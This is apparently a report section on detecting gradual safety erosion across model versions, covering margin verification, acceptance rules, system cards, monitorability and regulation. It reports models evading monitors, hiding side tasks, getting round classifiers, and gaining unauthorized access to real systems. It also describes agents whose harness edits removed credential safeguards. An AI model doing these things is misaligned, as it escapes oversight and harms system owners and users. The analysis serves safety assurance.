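Unlike separate margins, a limit on how far the output may fall at each input requires the developer to analyse both versions on the same input. For example, an update could swap the outgoing weights −2 and −1 in version 1 of the small network. The margin is 1 before and after, so comparing the margins would miss that the output falls from 2 to 1 at x = −1 and rises from 1 to 2 at x = 1.

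A differential bound also limits how far the margin can fall, so a joint analysis can rule out a large fall. It can't show that the margin has fallen, because the output may drop most at an input where it was well above the minimum.

Developers can also compare versions input by input without a proof. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, suggests measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. If each version abstains on 10 per cent of requests, their totals match, but the measure is 20 per cent if they abstain on entirely different requests.

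*RADE* notes that this measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. The measure also misses migration, because the margin can shrink over many versions before any outcome changes. The framework also recommends testing each update on a persistent set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from the usual requests.

### Measuring a margin

A verifier normally tries to prove that c·f(x) is at least 0. To measure the margin, the developer replaces 0 with a threshold t and varies t. A proof shows that the margin is at least t, while a counterexample shows that it is at most the value of c·f(x) at that input.

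Bisection narrows the gap between the two bounds by repeatedly testing the threshold halfway between them. The table shows this for an invented version with a true margin of 0.40 and starting bounds of 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | counterexample with output 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.24 | proof | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.36 | proof | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 0.42 | counterexample with output 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
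| 0.385 | proof | 0.385 | 0.41 |

Any search for bad inputs can give an upper bound on the new version's margin, and the old version's worst input is a good place to start. In the small network, version 1 has a certified margin of 1, with its lowest output at x = 1. Version 2 outputs 0.5 on that input, which proves that the margin has fallen before the verifier has run on version 2.

Lower bounds alone can give the wrong direction of change. Between versions 1 and 2 of the small network, the recorded bound rose even though the margin halved.

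*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a similar result for self-modifying agents scored under a time limit. Each accepted update can increase the number of tasks solved within the limit while the total number the agent can solve falls, because the test counts slow successes as failures. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget. A developer tracking margins could likewise give the verifier much more time on, say, every tenth version.

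Measuring a margin takes more computation than checking whether it is positive. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reports a closely related measurement, using bisection to find the largest change to an image that provably leaves a classifier's label the same. If a query times out, the search's upper and lower bounds stay where they were. With an ordinary verifier, the search reached the required precision for only 160 of 1,000 handwritten digits before time ran out.

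### Reusing conflicts between thresholds

The queries in a bisection are nearly identical, so the verifier repeats much of its work. The same paper, published in March 2026, reduces this by storing conflicts. A conflict is a combination of ReLU states, each on or off, that provably cannot produce a forbidden output. When a later query reaches a subproblem with that combination, the verifier drops the subproblem immediately. A logic solver also uses the stored conflicts to work out whether other ReLUs must be on or off.

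On the digits, this raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185 and cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds, a 1.35x speedup. The paper's largest speedup, 1.9x, comes from a different task, in which the verifier repeatedly splits an input region that is too hard to check all at once.

Reusing conflicts is sound only if the new query's inputs lie within the old input region and its forbidden outputs are among the old forbidden outputs. In a margin measurement, the forbidden outputs are those below the threshold t, so lowering t leaves fewer of them. Conflicts therefore remain valid when t goes down, but not when it goes up.

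In version 2 of the small network, the lowest output when the first ReLU is on is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, the verifier can therefore store the conflict that no input with this ReLU on gives a forbidden output. This is false at a threshold of 0.6, because x = 1 gives 0.5. If the verifier reused the conflict at that threshold, it would certify a margin of 0.6 when the true margin is 0.5.

In the bisection above, the query at 0.36 can use conflicts from the query at 0.50, but not those from 0.24. The final query, at 0.385, can use conflicts from both 0.42 and 0.50. The paper's experiments changed the input region rather than the threshold, so they don't show how much time reusing conflicts would save when measuring margins.

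Conflicts are conclusions about one particular network, so they become invalid when the weights change, unlike the tree of splits that Ugare and colleagues reuse. A developer could use both, carrying the tree from version to version and the conflicts from higher thresholds to lower ones within each version.

### Proving that the margin fell

Measurement gives each version a lower and an upper bound on its margin. A fall is proven only if the new version's upper bound is below the old version's lower bound. Suppose version 0's margin is between 0.385 and 0.41, and version 1's true margin is 0.37, with bounds of 0.355 and 0.38. The fall is proven, because 0.38 is less than 0.385. If the search for bad inputs had stopped with version 1's upper bound at 0.39, the developer could not have said whether the margin fell.

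The developer needs a policy for such undecided cases. One option is to reject a version only when a decrease is proven. But if each bound can be off by 0.02, a decrease of almost 0.04 can pass at every update, so a rule against any decrease in practice allows small ones.

The opposite policy is to accept a version only when the developer can prove that the margin did not fall. If each version's margin is bounded separately, even an exact copy of the old version would fail this test unless the lower and upper bounds were equal, because the copy's lower bound would be below the old version's upper bound. A joint analysis of both versions avoids this problem by proving that identical copies differ by 0.

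It also helps to compare versions that are further apart. If the margin falls by 0.03 per update, it falls by 0.15 over five updates, a change that even fairly rough bounds can establish. This doesn't help with differential verification, which requires the versions to have similar weights.

### One series under seven rules

Consider a constructed series that starts with a margin of 0.40 and loses 0.03 at each update. Assume that the developer knows every margin exactly and continues the series after a rejection, to see when each rule would have stopped it. The seven rules are:

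- **Fixed check:** the margin must be at least 0.
- **Predecessor tolerance:** the margin may be at most 0.05 below the previous version's.
- **Relative loss:** each version must keep at least 90 per cent of the previous version's margin.
- **Total budget:** the margin may be at most 0.10 below that of version 0.
- **Cumulative-sum alarm:** a running total of recent falls must not exceed 0.05.
- **Best earlier version:** the margin may be at most 0.05 below the highest margin so far.
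- **No decrease:** the margin may not fall at all.

The cumulative-sum alarm comes from industrial quality control. Its running total starts at 0 and changes with each version:

new total = old total + fall in margin − 0.01, but never below 0

The 0.01 is an allowance for ordinary variation. Larger falls add to the total, while rises in the margin reduce it.

| Version | Margin | Loss from previous version | Total loss from version 0 | Cumulative sum |
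|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 7.5% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 8.1% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 8.8% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 9.7% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 10.7% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The no-decrease rule rejects version 1, and the comparison with the best earlier version rejects version 2. The alarm sounds at version 3, the total budget runs out at version 4, and the relative-loss rule rejects version 5. The fixed check passes every version up to version 13, which has a margin of 0.01, and fails version 14. The predecessor tolerance never rejects a version, even after the margin becomes negative.

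This order depends largely on the numbers chosen. With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.10, the total-budget rule would also reject version 2, because version 0 happens to be the best in the series. The result for the predecessor tolerance depends less on the number chosen, since every version would pass with any tolerance of 0.03 or more.

The order in which the rules first reject a version depends on the series. The next table gives the first version each rule rejects in the original series and in three others. In "slow fall", the margin falls by 0.01 per update. In "gain, then fall", it rises from 0.40 to 0.60 at version 1, then falls by 0.03 per update. In "alternating", it switches between 0.40 and 0.37.

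| Rule | Original series | Slow fall | Gain, then fall | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | 14 | 41 | 22 | never |
| Predecessor tolerance | never | never | never | never |
| Relative loss | 5 | 32 | 13 | never |
| Total budget | 4 | 11 | 12 | never |
| Cumulative-sum alarm | 3 | never | 4 | never |
| Best earlier version | 2 | 6 | 3 | never |
| No decrease | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The alarm responds quickly to the larger falls but doesn't respond to the slow one, because a fall of 0.01 per version exactly equals the allowance. The margin can therefore reach zero without triggering the alarm. A total budget detects the slow fall at version 11, so a developer could sensibly use both.

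### Where these rules come from

Some of these rules have counterparts in published work, but there they apply to average scores rather than certified margins. The predecessor tolerance resembles the Reset rule from the simulations of medical software. The total budget is closest to a proposal in Lonkar (2026), *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, for agents that change their own prompts, memory or tools. Under this proposal, a new version must improve on the current one in at least one main objective and stay within a set tolerance of a fixed reference version on every protected capability.

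*SAHOO* (2026) estimates the probability that a self-improving system's next result will fall more than a set amount below its best earlier result, but it tracks quality rather than safety. *GUARD* (2026) adopts a change only if the system's score rises, which is slightly stricter than forbidding a decrease. Its guarantee against downward drift covers only the system's review of its own work on the tasks used to make that decision.

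This report adapts the relative-loss rule and the cumulative-sum alarm from control engineering and quality control. None of the sources discussed here proposes either one for successive model versions.

A total budget needs very little record-keeping. If version 0 has a margin of 0.40, every later version must have a margin of at least 0.30. A verifier can check each version alone against that threshold, so the rule amounts to a stricter specification whose limit depends on version 0.

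### Relative loss as a barrier condition

The relative-loss rule has the same form as a condition that engineers use to keep robots and vehicles within safe limits. Let h be a number that is at least 0 in every safe state. A discrete-time control barrier function guarantees that in each safe state the controller has some action for which

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now), where 0 < γ ≤ 1

According to *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), γ sets how aggressively the system may approach the boundary of the safe region. If h is the margin and each step is an update, γ = 0.1 gives the 10 per cent rule. With γ = 1, the condition only requires the next margin to be at least 0, which is the fixed check. As γ nears 0, the condition approaches the no-decrease rule.

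Applying the condition to k successive updates shows that the final margin is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times the original. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses this argument to prove that a system starting in the safe region stays there. For γ = 0.1 and 20 updates, the factor is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so a margin of 0.40 could shrink to about 0.05 even if every update meets the condition.

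The rule therefore slows the approach to the edge but doesn't stop it at any positive margin. This is often acceptable for a vehicle, which may need to drive close to an obstacle without touching it. A developer who suspects that the specification is slightly wrong will want the series to stop earlier. They can apply the condition to the margin minus a reserve, such as 0.20, so that the margin can never fall below the reserve. In the 0.40 series, the modified rule rejects version 1 because the excess over 0.20 shrinks by 15 per cent.

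The permitted loss in a year also depends on how often the developer releases a version. Two updates can reduce the margin by 19 per cent, and twelve by 72 per cent. Control engineers face the same issue when they choose how often to sample a system. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) derives the limit for each step from a limit in continuous time, so shorter steps allow smaller losses. A developer could similarly set the permitted loss per year and divide it among the updates.

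### An experiment on losses that audits miss

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) tested several acceptance rules on agents that edit their own harness, the prompts and rules around a fixed language model. The agents' notes contained login details, some belonging to other users, and the agents had four written safeguards against using the wrong ones. The safeguards overlapped, so removing one often had no visible effect.

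The researchers measured each harness's redundancy, the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would push the rate of harm above 5 per cent. Redundancy is a count, unlike the margins above, but it can also shrink unnoticed. The original harness had a redundancy of 2. At each of eight steps, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard and used an acceptance rule to decide whether to keep the change. The table gives results over six runs per rule. The last column shows how often a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused login details when run in the final harnesses.

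| New harness must | Runs ending above the harm limit | Average redundancy left | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Also pass a harm audit of 120 runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Solve more tasks and stay within the harm limit without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Show a statistically significant gain in tasks solved | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

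The harm audit kept every final harness within the limit, but redundancy still fell, and the loss became visible only when the model changed. This resembles migration under a fixed check. However, the researchers introduced the deletions themselves to test the rules, so the results don't show how often real updates remove safeguards.

The significance test preserved the most redundancy here, but only because deleting a safeguard made almost no difference to the number of tasks solved. In a second environment, where some safeguards interfered with the task, deleting them improved performance, and the test often approved the deletions. More data made this worse because the test could then detect smaller gains, including those from removing safeguards. When a safeguard reduced task success by 15 percentage points, all six runs stayed within the harm limit with 20 tasks per decision, but all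 six exceeded it with 40.

### False alarms and blocked improvements

A strict rule also blocks useful updates. In the one-parameter model described earlier, performance is x, the margin is 1 − x, and version 0 has x = 0.3. The no-decrease rule stops all progress, because every gain in performance lowers the margin. A total budget of 0.10 allows performance to reach 0.4. The 10 per cent relative-loss rule allows about 0.91 after 20 updates, but the margin falls below 0.09.

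So and colleagues measured this drawback directly. A change that produced a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points in task success passed their significance test in only 8 per cent of decisions, compared with 96 per cent under the rule that accepted any apparent gain. When they relaxed the test, it accepted the useful change 54 per cent of the time, but also accepted 17 per cent of safeguard deletions whose effects were hidden by another safeguard. Requiring every harness to work with any single safeguard removed lowered task success by 35 percentage points in the second environment.

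Uncertain measurements block further updates. In simulations, Lonkar found that the proposed rule accepted only 53 to 76 per cent of beneficial updates when each sample had 5,000 observations, and all of them when each had 20,000. The simulated updates had large, clearly separated effects, so real ones could need more data.

With certified bounds, the verifier can cause a false alarm. If it runs out of time earlier on one version than on the previous one, the lower bound drops even when the margin hasn't. Requiring an upper bound before declaring a fall prevents this error. For the cumulative-sum alarm, a larger allowance also reduces false alarms, but it lets faster declines go undetected.

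### Choosing and replacing the reference version

A fixed reference can be too weak, as it was for the Baseline rule. In the "gain, then fall" series, the total budget lets the margin drop from 0.60 to 0.30 before it rejects a version, because it measures the drop from version 0, whose margin was only 0.40. The comparison with the best earlier version rejects the decline at version 3.

The best earlier version can also be a poor standard. A cautious early controller might keep a wide distance from every obstacle because it barely moves. Requiring later versions to match its margin would rule out every version that did the job properly. If the developer estimates margins from a sample, the highest estimate so far is likely to be partly luck, and later versions have to match it.

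Developers will therefore sometimes need to change the reference. Lonkar proposes treating each replacement as a test of its own, in which the new reference must be at most a set amount worse than the old one. The permitted losses add up:

total permitted loss = current tolerance + sum of the tolerances used for replacements

With a tolerance of 0.05 and two replacements at 0.03 each, a version could be up to 0.11 worse than the original reference. If the developer replaced the reference after every update, the rule would become a predecessor tolerance, but the developer would still have a record of the growing total. The sum is valid only if the score and the kind of data stay the same.

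### Losses that nobody measures

A single margin measures only the tightest requirement, so it hides changes in the others. Suppose a classifier must score "cat" above "dog" and above "fox" on a certain image, and its smallest leads are 0.40 over dog and 2.0 over fox. An update that cuts the lead over fox to 0.5 leaves the overall margin at 0.40, and none of the seven rules detects it. The developer can track a separate margin for each requirement, but each additional series can produce more false alarms.

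*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that testing by category of risk can reveal regressions that an overall score conceals. It describes a small manual comparison of programming tasks across several Claude models, in which database and login functions stayed stable while tasks that required structured data in JSON changed more.

A rule can protect only the quantities that the developer has thought to measure. So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts automatically, on the harness with the login details. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had rewritten the template for the agent's notes to include an instruction to log in with whatever details were stored there. The original model caused no harm with these harnesses. With the weaker model, the two harnesses led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared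 with none of 80 for the original harness. The redundancy measure could not detect the change because it counted only the four labelled safeguards, which were all still there.

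## What can be applied to large models today?

The rules in the previous section require either a certified margin or a score that can be compared across versions. Nobody can yet certify a useful margin for a large language model, so developers rely on test scores, but the tests often change between releases.

### How far verifiers are from a language model

The verification competition gives a fair picture of what the tools attempt. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 round had 16 main benchmarks and 9 additional ones. A benchmark is a set of related problems, such as whether one classifier keeps its label on each of 100 slightly altered images. Each problem has a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours. The tools ran on rented machines with at most one graphics processor and up to 24 GB of graphics memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights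 of a 12-billion-parameter model would fill that memory and leave no room for computing bounds.

The benchmarks included the ACAS-XU collision-avoidance networks, several classifiers of small photographs, and VGG16, an image network from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. Seven tools finished the competition. α,β-CROWN came first and attempted every benchmark, though it didn't necessarily solve every problem in them. A correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

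Some teams already give up full proof on the harder problems. NNV, which came fifth, now includes a method that handles larger networks and input regions better but offers only probabilistic guarantees.

Both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, the third-placed tool, accept transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The size of the network and the question a developer wants answered are therefore greater obstacles than the architecture. Scrivens's experiment on GPT-2, described earlier, shows that size becomes a problem even in a small language model.

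Large models also have too many possible inputs to check individually. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A verifier for images avoids this problem by covering only small changes to one picture. There is no equally natural way to define a small change to a prompt, because changing one word can reverse a request and changing every word can leave its meaning the same.

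The standard condition, c·f(x) ≥ 0, is also too limited. It can require that a certain token never gets the highest score after a certain prompt, but it can't express "gives no useful help with a weapon", which depends on a long answer and on what the reader already knows. A developer could train a second model to score answers for harm and require that score to stay low, but even a complete proof would then establish only that the second model always gives low scores.

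What developers can certify today is a small part attached to a large model, such as the hate-speech classifiers described earlier.

### What a pass on a sample establishes

Developers test each new model and publish the results in a document called a system card. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, the specification combines written descriptions with numerical thresholds. One description covers a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. For long virology tasks, a score above 0.80 counts as notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one such task and 0.872 on another.

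Crossing that threshold did not block the release. Anthropic was already applying the protections it uses for models that might help people make known weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. The thresholds are one input to a judgement about the model and its safeguards together. This matters for re-verification because a developer can change the safeguards without changing the weights. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards.

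The tested parameters are sometimes not the released ones either. Anthropic tested Opus 5's ability to do AI research on an earlier snapshot that it judged to be representative. This is reasonable for a test, because the result probably carries over to a similar model. But a proof about the snapshot would not by itself cover the released model, which is a different version.

A model that passes every test in a sample may also still fail occasionally. If it behaves well in all of n independent trials, its rate of bad behaviour is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even at that rate, a model that produces a million responses a day could misbehave up to 100 times daily.

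Anthropic monitors its staff's use of new models. It reports that Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the same upper limit for a similar list of behaviours. The versions could still differ a great deal, because both statements would be true even if the rate had nearly doubled, from 0.005 to just under 0.01 per cent.

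A developer would need roughly 470,000 responses from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that doubling with an ordinary test at the 5 per cent significance level. Internal monitoring may well provide that many, but a set of a few hundred prompts can't.

### The tests change too

A cross-version comparison assumes that both versions took the same test. In practice, developers fix, replace and retire tests as models improve. Anthropic updated a virology test between the July and September cards so that it would work with newer models' settings, and ran two older models on the new form:

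| Model | Original form | Updated form |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.58 |

Opus 5 scored 0.03 higher than Mythos 5 on the original test form and 0.04 lower on the updated one. Comparing Opus 5's July score with Mythos 5.1's September score shows a small fall, from 0.59 to 0.58, while on the same form the score rises from 0.55 to 0.58. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter for weapons risk, which seems right. But a tolerance of 0.02 would be useless here, because changing the test form moves the gap between two unchanged models by 0.07.

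Rerunning old models on a new test, as Anthropic did, is the best remedy. It requires the developer to keep the old models and rerun them each time the test changes.

The criterion for a safety label can change between model versions, as can the test. One evaluation asks a model to design DNA fragments that evade the screening methods used by DNA synthesis companies. In July, Anthropic defined "high concern" as evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, the definition required a model to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method, which is much harder. Opus 5 had designed viable fragments for seven of the ten pathogens on at least one method, while Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen, and these figures are hard to compare. Anthropic doubts that the test predicts success in a real laboratory and intends to drop it, so the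 change may have had no practical effect. Still, readers can learn little about a trend from a label such as "below high concern" unless they also know how it was defined each time.

Other tests stop being informative because models outgrow them. Anthropic used to rule out dangerous research ability only if a model failed a set of AI research tasks. By July, Opus 5 exceeded the highest human threshold on all but two. On one task, it made code run 449 times faster, where a speedup of 300 counted as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic still publishes the scores for comparison, but it now bases its conclusion on other evidence, chiefly that staff who used Opus 5 every day did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. There is no obvious way to use such judgements to measure the change from one version to the next.

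Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on it (95 per cent interval 158.0 to 167.3), and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, so an old model's published score can shift slightly even if the model hasn't changed.

### Which earlier model is the reference?

How much testing a new Claude model receives depends on how it compares with the most capable model already assessed. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5 in biology and chemistry, so it ran only automated tests. It skipped expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people complete a task.

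The argument depends on Opus 5 being weaker than Mythos 5, and the automated tests didn't establish that, since Opus 5 equalled or beat Mythos 5 on several of them. Anthropic points to a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts. In one it delivered 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and in the other it delivered nothing. It got stuck checking its own work both times. Three runs are weak evidence for ranking the models, as Anthropic partly concedes when it says it has not run such experiments at scale. Later training that fixed the excessive checking could also remove the difference without noticeably raising the automated scores.

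Whether Mythos 5.1 counts as progress also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. On Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another for bad conduct, Mythos 5.1 did better overall than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but slightly worse than Opus 5, the best earlier model. It would therefore fail under a rule that allowed no decline from the best earlier model. Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. Anthropic reports both the improvements and the declines, but there is no published tolerance for how large a decline would be too much.

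### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic also rates the overall risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, causes severe harm. The rating is given in words, and it stayed the same over several releases before changing in August 2026.

The series starts with Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic described the assessment as unchanged in the card for Opus 4.8, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Claude Opus 4.8*. It kept "very low" in the cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for Claude Sonnet 5 and for Opus 5.

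| Assessment | Alignment risk | Comparison given |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | very low | higher than for previous models |
| Opus 4.8 | very low | unchanged since Mythos Preview |
| Sonnet 5, June | very low | higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Opus 5, July | very low | unchanged since Mythos Preview |
| Risk Report, August | low | raised |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | low | no higher than in the August report |

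Twice in this table, the assessed risk rose but the label did not change. Like the result of a fixed check, a verbal category such as "very low" can stay the same for some time while the assessed risk rises. Mowshowitz reads the series as showing this kind of rise and argues that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. The cards support the claim that Anthropic thought risk had risen at particular points, but the categories can't be used to measure a steady rise. They are also easy to confuse. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary of the Fable 5 card from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment later in the card.

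The change in August did not come from a new release. Each Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models together, and this one described the position on 15 July, before Opus 5 came out. The September card attributes the new rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed by the company on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.

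The company learned more about models it had already rated. Mythos 5 had the same weights in August as in June, when the company rated its risk "very low". The Opus 5 card appeared six days before the first disclosure, and its rating depended on background expectations that the incidents later called into question.

The incidents may not fully explain the change in the company-wide rating, because the same report included two other developments, either of which could affect it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, says that Anthropic formalized its model of misalignment risk in the report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company also revealed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic names only the incidents as the reason for the change, and an outsider can't tell how much each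 of the three contributed.

According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the same report revised a second rating, raising the risk for known chemical and biological weapons. The company made this change because of a gap it disclosed in its classifiers, which it had failed to notice for eleven months, and not because of model behaviour. Several releases had relied on those classifiers in the meantime, which makes this a practical case of the shared error discussed earlier.

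*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, also questions the evidence behind individual ratings. It argues that several of the card's reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons that the card's own findings put in doubt. It mentions models that recognise when they are being tested, and judges that are similar to the models they assess. The post does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. But if the judge and the tested model share a blind spot, comparing two versions with that judge will not reveal it.

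### When a new version is harder to check

A verifier's proof is equally strong whether or not the network has information about it. The strength of a language model test can depend on whether the model has information about the test, and updating the model can weaken the test.

Many developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in the model card a "substantial decrease" in how well this text can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. For most output lengths, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

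OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, largely in tests that instructed them to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may mostly be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

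The newer model behaved better in the alignment tests, but one of the main ways of noticing misbehaviour became less reliable. A developer who tracked only violations would record only the improvement. The evidence doesn't show that Astra misbehaved undetected, but it is a reason to track monitorability separately across versions, with its own tolerance.

Anthropic similarly reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning text and at finishing hidden side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Opus 5 recognised that it was being tested more often than the company would like, although less often than some other recent models.

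Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several outside experts objected to OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, asked for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. Such a standard could hold every model to a fixed minimum, unlike a company's comparison with its latest competitor, which changes over time.

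### What triggers a full assessment

Anthropic issues a system card with each model release, explaining how the new model changes the conclusions of the most recent Risk Report. The Risk Report is a full reassessment of all models and safeguards, done every three to six months according to SiliconANGLE. Between Risk Reports, models that don't advance the company's capability frontier may skip the most laborious tests.

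On paper, change is measured from the last full assessment rather than the last release, which is better for catching gradual change. In practice, the cards use both baselines. In July, Anthropic described the alignment risk of Opus 5 as unchanged from both the original assessment of Mythos Preview and the recent card for Fable 5.

The comparison point then moves with each full assessment. Mythos 5.1 showed somewhat stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, and Anthropic concluded that these did not raise the risk above the August report's level, which was "low". In July, the same wording would have meant no higher than "very low". This is not improper, since the August rating described the risk and did not permit adding more. Still, a reader who sees only "no increase since the last report" in successive cards would miss the rise from "very low" to "low" in the August report itself.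 Verbal ratings also rule out the running total that Lonkar proposes for changes of reference.

### How the law counts changes

Regulators of medical devices have dealt with small updates for much longer. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, the manufacturer should compare the changed device with the most recently cleared version, even if it has released several others since, and consider the cumulative effect of the changes. The tenth update in a series may therefore need a new clearance even if none of the ten would need one when compared only with the version before it.

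The running total resets after each clearance, when the newly cleared version becomes the reference. The rule therefore limits movement only between clearances, and the review at each clearance has to deal with longer-term movement.

Since the end of 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the manufacturer will test them. Updates that follow the plan need no new submission. This is the closest legal counterpart to a certified region, although the plan relies on test procedures instead of a proof about every permitted version. When another device seeks clearance by comparison with one that has such a plan, the law requires the comparison to use the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes made under the plan. This prevents one way that a series of planned updates could lower the standard for later products.

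The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk AI system. A change is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial.

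The Act's definition uses the initial assessment as its reference, which favours measuring change from a fixed point. But it refers to "a change" in the singular and gives no rule for adding small changes together, so a provider could examine twenty updates one at a time and conclude that none affects compliance. The requirements still apply to the twentieth version, and a provider whose system has fallen below them is in breach even if no single update was substantial. However, a series of updates could bring a system close to noncompliance without any update being substantial or any requirement being breached. The FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance to consider this cumulative change, while the Act's definition leaves it to the provider.
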